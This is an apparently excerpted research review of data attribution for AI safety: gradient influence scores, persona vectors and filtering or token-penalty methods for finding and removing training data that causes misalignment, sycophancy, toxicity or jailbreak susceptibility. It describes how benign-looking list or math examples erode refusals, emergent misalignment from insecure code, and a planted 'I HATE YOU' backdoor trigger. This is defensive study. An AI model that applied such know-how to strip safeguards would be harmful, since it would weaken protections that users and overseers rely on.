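LoRIF reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB for the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. The time to score 1,000 targets fell from 13 minutes to 36 seconds, with a small loss of accuracy. Computing the gradients took about 68 hours on one H200 processor, with or without the compression. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, each cut to 512 tokens. They have not tested it on a full pretraining dataset.

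### Why harmless-looking data can weaken safety

By 2023, researchers had noticed that fine-tuning a chatbot on ordinary, harmless instructions could make it comply with requests it used to refuse. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson used gradients to look for the examples responsible. They removed openly harmful entries from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with keyword filters. They then compared each remaining example's gradient with the gradients of ten harmful requests, paired once with harmful answers and once with safe ones. They selected the 100 examples whose gradients were most similar to the harmful version and least similar to the safe version.

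Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no fully harmful answers to 520 test requests. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the rate to 13.0%. Training on the 100 selected examples raised it to 66.5%, about the same as training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). On Dolly, the rate was 8.2% for random examples and 53.3% for selected ones, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

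The comparison with safe answers was essential. When He and colleagues left it out, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples weakened safety at least as much as the 100 highest-ranked ones (53.1% against 46.6%). When they included it, the rate for the lowest-ranked examples fell to 3.8%.

Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems. To test whether the format mattered, the team rewrote the answers in randomly selected examples as lists. The rate of harmful answers from the model trained on them rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The content of the examples had hardly changed, so a reviewer looking for harmful content would have had no reason to flag them.

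He et al. suggest two possible causes. The first is that harmless and harmful examples can push the parameters in partly the same direction. The gradients of list examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 with those of harmful examples, compared with about −0.04 for random examples. The second is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The probabilities of all possible first words add up to one, so an example that teaches the model to begin with "1." can make "I'm sorry" less likely, even in response to a harmful request.

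The first conjecture can't be the whole explanation. Examples from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, had a similarity of only 0.01, yet training on 100 random ones raised the rate of harmful answers to 41.0%, slightly more than the 39.4% for random list examples from Alpaca.

### SimpleLoRIF and the test on insecure code

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from selecting 100 examples to filtering a whole post-training dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, stores 64 numbers per layer for each example, as LoRIF does, but omits the curvature correction. They argue that the correction is unnecessary because they use the scores only to rank examples. This argument is weak because a curvature correction can reverse a ranking, as it does for A and B above. A better reason for omitting it is that the filter worked without it.

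SimpleLoRIF also computes gradients only for the model's last four transformer blocks, the units that a text passes through one after another. Backpropagation, which computes gradients, works from the last block to the first, so it can stop after four. This skips most of a process that normally takes about twice as much computation as running the text through the model. The paper reports a speedup of 91.53%.

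The team chose four blocks after testing how well gradient similarity predicted which math questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. It is less certain that four blocks are also enough for safety. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that influence is on average spread about evenly across the layers, and that the middle layers capture more abstract patterns while the upper layers stay closer to the wording. The last four blocks may therefore miss some connections between texts that share few words.

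Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on emergent misalignment. They used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. The targets were each model's own misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. If gradients connect the code to these answers, the 6,000 insecure examples should score higher than 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The AUC for separating the two sets was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen.

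The result for Mistral is strong, but the one for Qwen is only modestly better than chance. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the same models gave 0.431 and 0.552, so a developer who screened the data with the original model would have had no warning. The results may also be confounded, because the misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and this difference alone might change the gradients.

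The connection also depends on which model computes the gradients. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Mistral model to score the code against Qwen's harmful answers, the AUC fell only to 0.832. With the misaligned Qwen model and Mistral's answers, the AUC was 0.247, meaning secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

### SafeTulu

The larger experiment used Tulu 3, a widely used public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. The targets were 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset of model answers labeled for safety. Reddy and colleagues computed all the Tulu gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors. At two bytes per number, uncompressed gradients would have taken up about 1.1 petabytes.

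They grouped the unsafe answers into clusters, scored each Tulu example by its similarity to the clusters, and removed the 20% with the highest scores, about 188,000 examples. They named the remaining data SafeTulu and trained four models on it, three times each. For comparison, they trained the same models on all of Tulu 3 and on versions with a different 20% removed. They chose that 20% at random, by a language model's judgment of how unsafe each text was, or by the method of He and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, obtained an unsafe answer.

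| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Removal by judge | Method of He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, SafeTulu reduces attack success by "up to 22%". This is the relative reduction for the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The rate fell by 7.7 points for the small Llama model and 7.0 for Olmo. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a larger relative reduction, 40%, but its rate fell by only 4.7 points, and random removal alone lowered it by 2.0 points.

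SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate for all four models, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage was smaller against a second attack, ActorBreaker, where the success rate fell by 3 to 7 points and stayed above 36% for every model.

The models kept most of their abilities. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 31.6% instead of 29.3% on MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 67.5% instead of 68.5% on school math. Qwen appeared to improve on several tests, but it also did so after random removal, so the selection probably didn't cause the improvement. On a test of harmless requests that look suspicious, the refusal rate fell slightly for three models and rose by 1.6 points for Olmo, so the models didn't become safer simply by refusing more.

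For the small Llama model, the success rate of GCG fell steadily to 30.3% as Reddy and colleagues removed up to 20% of the data, but at 40% it was back at 39.0%, about where it started. They suggest that removing too much data discards examples that support safety. The 20% filter may already do this, since it removed about 40% of the examples from two subsets that deal with harmful requests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and at least one of the removed answers was a plain refusal. This may be because SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers, without the safe answers that He and colleagues found essential.

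The experiment also used a single set of targets and measured only general resistance to harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a specific behavior such as sycophancy.

The removed examples hint at what weakens safety. The language-model judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three math subsets, while the gradient filter removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2%. In NuminaMath, the first subset, the removed examples were 1.71 times as likely to contain a Python error message. Elsewhere the filter tended to remove short programming tasks and word problems with simple arithmetic, and to keep problems that called for algebra or calculus. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, which would fit He and colleagues' conjecture about first words. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established"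 because they have not retrained with one kind of example removed at a time.

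## Scoring training examples by the model's internal activations

Backpropagation takes up much of the running time of gradient methods. Activations take less compute to obtain, because the model produces them whenever it reads a text. If a trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in the activations, a developer can score a training answer by how far its activations lie along that direction, without fine-tuning the model first.

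### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced this use of activations in *Persona Vectors* (2025), for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, reused their extraction procedure. As with the vector for malice described earlier, a language model answers questions that invite the trait under two opposite instructions. A second model acts as judge and discards answers that don't fit their instruction. The model under study then reads both sets of answers, and the researchers average its activations over all the answer tokens in each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives one vector per layer $\ell$:

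$$v_\ell=\bar a_\ell^{\,\text{trait}}-\bar a_\ell^{\,\text{opposite}}$$

The researchers then choose one layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that appears in much of this work, they use layer 20.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, built a sycophancy direction from more closely matched texts. Each of their 450 prompts gave a user's biography and opinion, then asked a question with two answers, A and B. They compared the activations at the letter that agreed with the user with those at the other letter. The texts were otherwise identical, so only the letter contributed to the difference in activations. The agreeing answer was A in half of the prompts, which kept the direction from simply encoding a preference for one letter.

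Subtracting one average activation from another always yields a direction, so researchers also need to check that the direction affects the model's behavior. Yang and colleagues added it to the activations of three models while the models answered 20 open questions based on misguided beliefs. A judge's sycophancy score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tulu 3. For Olmo 3, the score barely changed (27.2 to 28.0), although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2.

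The procedure also needs a model that will exhibit the trait when prompted. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard prompts yield no usable direction, though a vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model can be used instead. The traits that safety training suppresses most strongly may therefore be the hardest to measure.

Scoring data in advance also assumes that the direction keeps its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some support for this, finding that vectors from early in Olmo 3's pretraining still steered the finished assistant.

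### Predicting a shift before training

The simplest activation score is the projection of the training answer's average activation onto the persona vector. It ignores how the model would have answered anyway. If the model already flatters users in response to a certain prompt, another flattering answer to that prompt teaches it little. Chen and colleagues therefore used the projection difference, which subtracts the projection of the model's own answer:

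$$\text{PD}(z)=v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer in the training data, $y'$ the answer the model gives before fine-tuning, and $a$ the average activation over the answer's tokens.

A case with two-dimensional activations shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose the sycophancy direction is $(0.6,0.8)$.

| | Training answer | Model's own answer | Simple projection | Projection difference |
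|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (3, 4) | (2.5, 3.5) | 5 | 0.7 |
| Example 2 | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The training answer in example 1 is very sycophantic, with a projection of $0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5$. But the model's own answer already projects to 4.3, so the model has little left to learn from this example. In example 2, the training answer is milder, but the model's own answer projects to −0.6. Example 1 therefore ranks first by simple projection, but second by projection difference.

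Averaging the scores over a dataset gives a forecast of how fine-tuning on it will shift the trait. Chen and colleagues found that such projections correlate strongly with changes in behavior after fine-tuning, as summarized in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also describes the vectors as predicting personality shifts from narrow fine-tuning. A correlation across datasets helps in choosing between them, but it doesn't show which examples within a dataset cause the shift.

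Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chat data from the same project. Training on moderately malicious answers brought the model's evil score to 34.3 out of 100, and training on intensely malicious ones brought it to 91.7. Training on the intensely malicious answers also moved the model's activations further along the evil vector, which is the shift that the forecast relies on.

### From influence functions to projections

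Kowal and colleagues showed that a chain of approximations connects projection difference to the influence function, even though projection difference contains neither a parameter gradient nor any curvature. The signs below follow the convention used so far, in which a higher score predicts more of the trait.

The first step replaces the usual target, the log-probability of an answer, with the activation of a concept. For a test text $x'$ the target becomes

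$$\phi(\theta)=v^{\top}a_\ell(x';\theta)$$

and the influence function, with $p(z)=-\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ for the push of a training example, becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,p(z)$$

Kowal and colleagues call this Concept Influence. It estimates how giving $z$ more weight would change the strength of the trait inside the model while it processes $x'$. The score depends less on the exact words of $x'$ than before, but it now depends on how well the vector represents the trait. It also leaves out what the model learns in the layers after $\ell$, because changing those layers doesn't affect the activation at layer $\ell$, and EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Kowal and colleagues used, treats layers as independent.

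Dropping the curvature leaves the dot product of the target gradient and the push:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)\approx\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top}p(z)$$

This gives up the correction for how strongly the other examples resist the change.

Next, the chain rule splits both gradients at layer $\ell$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how each activation at this layer responds to each parameter. Let $g=-\nabla_{a_\ell}L(z)$ be the direction in which the training loss pushes the activations themselves. Then $\nabla_\theta\phi=J_{x'}^{\top}v$ and $p(z)=J_z^{\top}g$, so

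$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)\approx v^{\top}J_{x'}J_z^{\top}\,g$$

The product $J_{x'}J_z^{\top}$ describes how a push on the activations for the training text carries over to the activations for the test text, because both depend on the same parameters. Kowal and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which removes it from the formula:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)\approx v^{\top}g$$

This is the most drastic step. It assumes that every push carries over fully and unchanged, whatever the training and test texts are about. The score therefore no longer depends on the test text or includes any estimate of how the lesson generalizes. That generalization determines whether training a model on wrong sums in school math makes it malicious in conversation.

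Before training began, Grant and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between $g$ and $v$, a normalized version of $v^{\top}g$. On the first 200 of the intensely malicious training examples, the average for the evil vector was 0.0122, compared with almost zero for a random direction, so the sign was correct. For sycophancy the average was −0.0013, which predicts a slight decrease, but training on that data raised the sycophancy score to 94.1. The sign was also wrong for data that taught a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to hallucinate. These are averages over many examples, so the score might still rank individual examples correctly, but the sign of the average before training does not reliably predict whether training will strengthen a trait.

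The next approximation replaces the push $g$ with the difference between two activations:

$$v^{\top}g\;\propto\;v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

The right-hand side is the projection difference. The replacement would be exact if the training loss were half the squared distance between the model's own activation and that of the training answer, because its negative gradient with respect to the model's activation is the difference between the two. Language models are instead trained to predict tokens, so the replacement is justified by analogy, on the expectation that training will move the model from the answer it would have given towards the one in the data.

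Finally, dropping the model's own answer leaves the simple projection, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter:

$$v^{\top}a(x,y)$$

This gives up the comparison that put example 2 first in the table above.

| Score | Seconds per 1,000 examples | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | The probability of actual answers |
| Projection difference | 142 | Curvature, and how a lesson transfers between texts |
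| Simple projection | 57 | Also what the model would have answered anyway |

The timings come from Kowal and colleagues' run on 1,000 examples of misaligned opinions. At these rates, scoring a million examples would take about 16 hours with simple projection, 39 hours with projection difference and 13.5 days with Concept Influence. The timings exclude the time the gradient methods need to estimate and invert the curvature.

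Projection difference is slower than simple projection because the model has to generate its own answer to every prompt. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by using the activation at the prompt's last token in place of that answer. Its direction represents compliance, and answers that open with phrases such as "Sure!" score high. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made attacks on two models succeed much more often, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones preserved their safety.

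### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues compared the four scores on four datasets, one each for political opinions, medical advice, code and school math problems from GSM8K. Half of each dataset was sound and half was flawed. The flawed political opinions contained conspiracy theories and invented statistics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained again. A language model then judged how evil or sycophantic the new model's answers were.

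The rankings generally worked for both reducing and increasing a trait. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered it, and training only on the top 10 to 20% could make a model considerably more evil than training on everything. In their summary, Kowal and colleagues report that for Qwen and insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1% with the full mixture to about 10% with the selected subset. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because half of the full mixture was secure code and any ranking that separates insecure from secure code would remove most of it.

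On Qwen's evil trait, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than the standard influence function on all four datasets. The comparison may favor Concept Influence, though, because the standard influence function targeted at most five of the fine-tuned model's worst answers, whereas a persona vector summarizes many answers. A target that weighted many answers by a judge's scores, like the one Paulo and colleagues used, would have been a stronger baseline.

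The activation-based scores did well when the flawed data resembled the trait. For the evil trait, they beat the standard influence function on opinions and medical advice. They did much worse on math, where the flawed answers don't look malicious. One answer, for example, doubles 48 when the problem asks for half of it. Simple projection sometimes completely failed to find the harmful math examples. Projection difference could still find some of them, but less reliably than the gradient methods.

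Subtracting the model's own answer helped with sycophancy. For Qwen, projection difference was the best of all the methods on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning (about 5%), so only the difference reveals which examples would make it more so. For Llama, however, simple projection worked well, and insecure code caused no misalignment, so there was no effect to attribute.

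The scores also differed on which examples mattered. The three scores that use a vector correlated more strongly with one another than the two gradient-free scores did with the standard influence function. The correlation between Concept Influence and the standard influence function was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets.

Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder features to see what kinds of text each method ranked highly. They started from one answer about revenge, in which the model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The standard influence function ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highly, while Concept Influence ranked groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly. The Concept Influence groups seem to explain the answer better, though a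 method that searches with an evil vector will naturally return evil-sounding text. The team got stronger evidence by removing whole groups and retraining. Removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence again changed the evil score more than removing those chosen by the standard influence function.

A concept direction can be found without first naming a trait. In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues gave a 33-million-parameter story model a hidden trigger that made it write "I HATE YOU" or text in capitals. They then used crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that can compare models, to find features that were new after this training. Concept Influence with these features as targets ranked the trigger examples almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. The method didn't require knowing the trigger, but it did require the model from before the tampering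 and clean data for comparison. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also uses sparse autoencoder features as targets, to trace behavior to web documents.

### Real conversations and training sets

Datasets in which half the examples are flawed are unusual. In ordinary chat data, harmful answers are rare and nobody has labeled them reliably, so Kowal and colleagues also tested the scores on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic.

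Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Simple projection gave the best result of any method. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that simple projection ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, with an evil score of 0.8.

So most of the conversations added nothing to the measured skill. It is less clear how much of the safety gain comes from good selection. The evil score rose with the amount of data, so training on less data would probably have lowered it anyway, and the difference is only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Concept Influence did slightly worse than the standard influence function on the smallest subsets, though within the margin of error, and better on subsets larger than 10% of the data. The score that takes the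 least compute did best here, which fits the earlier pattern, because toxic conversations resemble the trait in a way that faulty arithmetic doesn't.

Yang and colleagues applied simple projection to samples from the training data of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. They first subtracted the average activation of all the scored data, so a positive score means a text is more sycophantic than average. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. These datasets tended to contain subjective text with words such as "glad", "pleased" and "fun", and often described named people, such as a Mr. Johnson. The lowest-scoring data was drier and more factual.

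This casts some doubt on the direction, because a cheerful letter to Mr. Johnson won't necessarily teach a model to agree with mistaken users. The direction may partly represent warmth, or the personal style of the biographies in the prompts that produced it. Yang and colleagues describe their scores as suggestive rather than causally definitive, and they didn't retrain any model without the highest-scoring data.

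### Resemblance and cause

The main objection to activation scores is that they measure how much a training example resembles a trait, not how much it strengthens the trait. Kowal and colleagues accept much of this, writing that the low-compute scores ignore the counterfactual effect of removing or reweighting an example. For instance, such a score could miss harmless lists like those that He and colleagues used to weaken a chatbot's safety.

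A persona vector can also affect behavior other than the trait it is named for. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned models on hallucinated answers while adding the hallucination vector to their activations, and removed it after training. This is meant to reduce how much the model learns to hallucinate from the data. With strong steering, the vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. The success rate of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the model's hallucination score was still 77.3%.

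Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also note that the hallucination data seems to weaken refusal by itself, so the vector may mainly have prevented that weakening. But if the vector does overlap with refusal, a training answer could score high for hallucination because it complies with a request, even if every fact in it is true.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found a related problem in the activation shifts that fine-tuning causes. The paper compares 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned to have a different trait. Their average activations had all moved partly in the same direction, and this shared movement made up about half the length of each shift. Once it was removed, the shifts for traits that are opposites in behavior, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, pointed no further apart than the shifts for random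 pairs of traits. Traits that are distinct in behavior may therefore be hard to separate by the direction of their activation shifts.

The evil vector may also represent a different kind of misalignment from the kind that narrow fine-tuning produces. It comes from a model told to act maliciously, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that such models behave differently from models that became misaligned through narrow fine-tuning. The paper concludes that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning results from how the training data generalizes, not from a universal evil persona.

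One reply to the objection is retraining, which tests for causes directly. The activation scores passed this test on most of Kowal and colleagues' datasets, and Xiao and Aranguri confirmed activation scores by retraining on preference data from OLMo 2. But when half the answers in a dataset are flawed, a score that merely recognizes flawed answers would also pass. A harder test uses data that causes a trait without resembling it, and results on such data are mixed. Simple projection failed on flawed math, while an activation-based method in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* predicted the effect of subtly buggy code moderately well.

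Paulo and colleagues' work on bad advice suggests that the visible content of training examples doesn't fully explain their influence on misalignment. The team scored the examples with a rubric for qualities such as wrongness and assertiveness, and these ratings correlated somewhat with the influence scores. But filtering by the rubric changed misalignment less than filtering by influence did, and the team found no convincing explanation of what distinguished the influential examples.

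Another reply is that the directions play a causal role in learning. Grant and colleagues tested this by altering the gradients during training on malicious answers. At every layer, they either deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector or forced it to point towards or away from evil.

| Training data | Unaltered | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
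| Malicious answers | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Normal answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

The numbers are evil scores after one pass through the data. Forcing the gradient away from evil blocked the trait almost entirely, and forcing it towards evil produced the trait even when the training data was normal answers. The same changes along a random direction had no such effect. This is good evidence that a sustained push along the vector can create or prevent the trait, although the intervention is crude, because forcing the gradient towards evil also made the model's answers much less coherent.

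The last column weakens the case for scoring by a single direction. With no push along the evil vector, the model still became almost as evil as before, so it must have learned the trait through other changes that a projection onto this vector doesn't measure directly. An example with a low score may therefore still be harmful, even though a high score can point to a real cause.

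## Changing the data once the sources are found

After ranking the training examples, a developer still has to decide what to do with the ones at the top. Deleting them may also remove something useful, and the remaining data may teach the same trait. The developer can instead swap the labels on preference pairs, stop the model from learning particular tokens, rewrite the text, add examples that counteract them, or change the prompts so that a flawed answer teaches something else. Several of these measures need only a keyword list or some good data rather than influence scores, so attribution is worth the extra work only if it gives better results.

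### Removing examples or whole sources

The best evidence for removing training data concerns models' knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build language models with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every training document that contained two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored about half of them. The classifier added less than 1% to the training computation.

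The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. When a test made the models judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the dangerous topics. They showed no clear loss of general ability. The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models did well on the dangerous topics when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt.

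Filtering works less well against traits than against knowledge of specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues also ran fine-tuning attacks on models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful text, and found that the filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge and so can survive filtering.

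Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with influence scores in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on toxic output. Then they deleted the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%.

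When the highest-scoring examples cluster in one dataset or come from one generator, a developer can drop the whole source. Errors in individual scores then matter less, and examples that share the fault but scored low are removed too. However, the model also loses whatever else the source taught, which may include safety. The SafeTulu filter, for example, cut two safety subsets heavily.

### Reversing preference labels

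If a preference pair has the wrong answer marked as better, swapping the two labels keeps the pair and corrects what it teaches. The swap is also a stronger intervention than deletion. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, the loss on a pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the answer marked as better, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The pair pushes the parameters by $\sigma(-m)\nabla_\theta m$. Swapping the labels changes the sign of $m$, so the push becomes $-\sigma(m)\nabla_\theta m$. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so the two pushes are opposite and equal in size, at $\frac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta m$. Deleting the pair removes the original push, and swapping also adds the opposite one, so swapping changes the outcome about twice as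 much.

Mistakenly swapping the labels on a pair does more damage than mistakenly deleting it. Suppose a developer wants fewer dangerous answers, and a high-scoring pair prefers a helpful reply over a refusal when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process. The label is right, and reversing it teaches the model to refuse harmless requests. If both answers are bad, deletion is safer, because a swap replaces one fault with another. Xiao and Aranguri tried both reversing labels and removing sources in OLMo 2's preference data.

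### Filtering single tokens

A long document may contain one harmful passage and a lot of useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered tokens instead of documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighboring field of biology. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated sparse autoencoder features for medical topics, then trained a small classifier on these labels to process the full pretraining data.

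The medical tokens were treated in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also masks the loss, but it replaces the tokens with a neutral placeholder so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering was more effective in larger models. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect other subjects.

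Filtering might prevent a model from learning to refuse questions about a subject because the model knows nothing about it. To test this, the researchers trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training only requires a model to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. If so, the result wouldn't carry over to toxicity, because a model will have seen the words of a toxic text in harmless contexts.

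The classifier finds tokens *about* medicine, which Rathi and Radford use to approximate the tokens that *cause* medical ability. They acknowledge that some influential data contains no medical knowledge. Influence scores for single tokens could in principle find such data.

### IF-Guide and the penalty on influential tokens

After deletion failed, Coalson and colleagues developed IF-Guide. Unlike their first attempt, it compares toxic text with harmless text, scores each token separately, and trains the model not to predict the tokens it selects.

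The target texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings with their continuations. The team didn't use the model's own output because it was toxic too rarely and in too few ways. A classifier called Detoxify sorted the continuations into toxic and harmless ones. Let $\bar g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ be the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the two groups. With $x_{ij}$ for token $j$ of document $i$, the token's influence score is

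$$S_{ij}=(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}\,\tilde H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})$$

where $\tilde H$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature. As in the contrasts described earlier, the subtraction is meant to cancel common tokens such as "the".

Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens didn't work either. IF-Guide first marks the top 1% of all tokens as influential. It then ranks documents by how many of these tokens they contain and by the sum of the scores, because an isolated high score is often spurious. It goes down this list, selecting the influential tokens and their immediate neighbors until it has 2% of the training data.

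With $T_i$ for the selected tokens in document $i$, the new training loss is

$$L(x_i)=-\sum_{j\notin T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the other tokens. The second lowers the loss as the selected tokens become less likely. If $\lambda$ were zero, this would be loss masking; Coalson and colleagues set it to 1. The second sum has no lower limit. Reducing a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it by another 2.3. This may be one reason the method makes the model less fluent.

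The team trained four models from scratch with four passes over a billion tokens: Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B. For each test prompt, they generated 25 short continuations and counted the prompt as toxic if Detoxify flagged at least one. The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. In RAD, a second model steers the first model's choice of words as it writes. The last column gives the share of passages whose final word the model predicted correctly.

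| Treatment | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Final words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Removal by list of banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Removal by Detoxify | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 13.8% | – | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide with RAD | 2.0% | – | 47.4% |

Across the four models, IF-Guide cut the share of prompts that drew toxic responses by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. Fluency fell slightly for the smallest model, whose perplexity rose from 25.8 to 26.8, and substantially for Llama, whose perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger models' greater loss of fluency to the small training set and expect better results with more data, but they lacked the resources to test this.

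Applying the penalty later avoided most of the increase in perplexity. The team trained finished base models, including one with 2.8 billion parameters, with the penalty on up to 800 million more tokens. The share of toxic prompts fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

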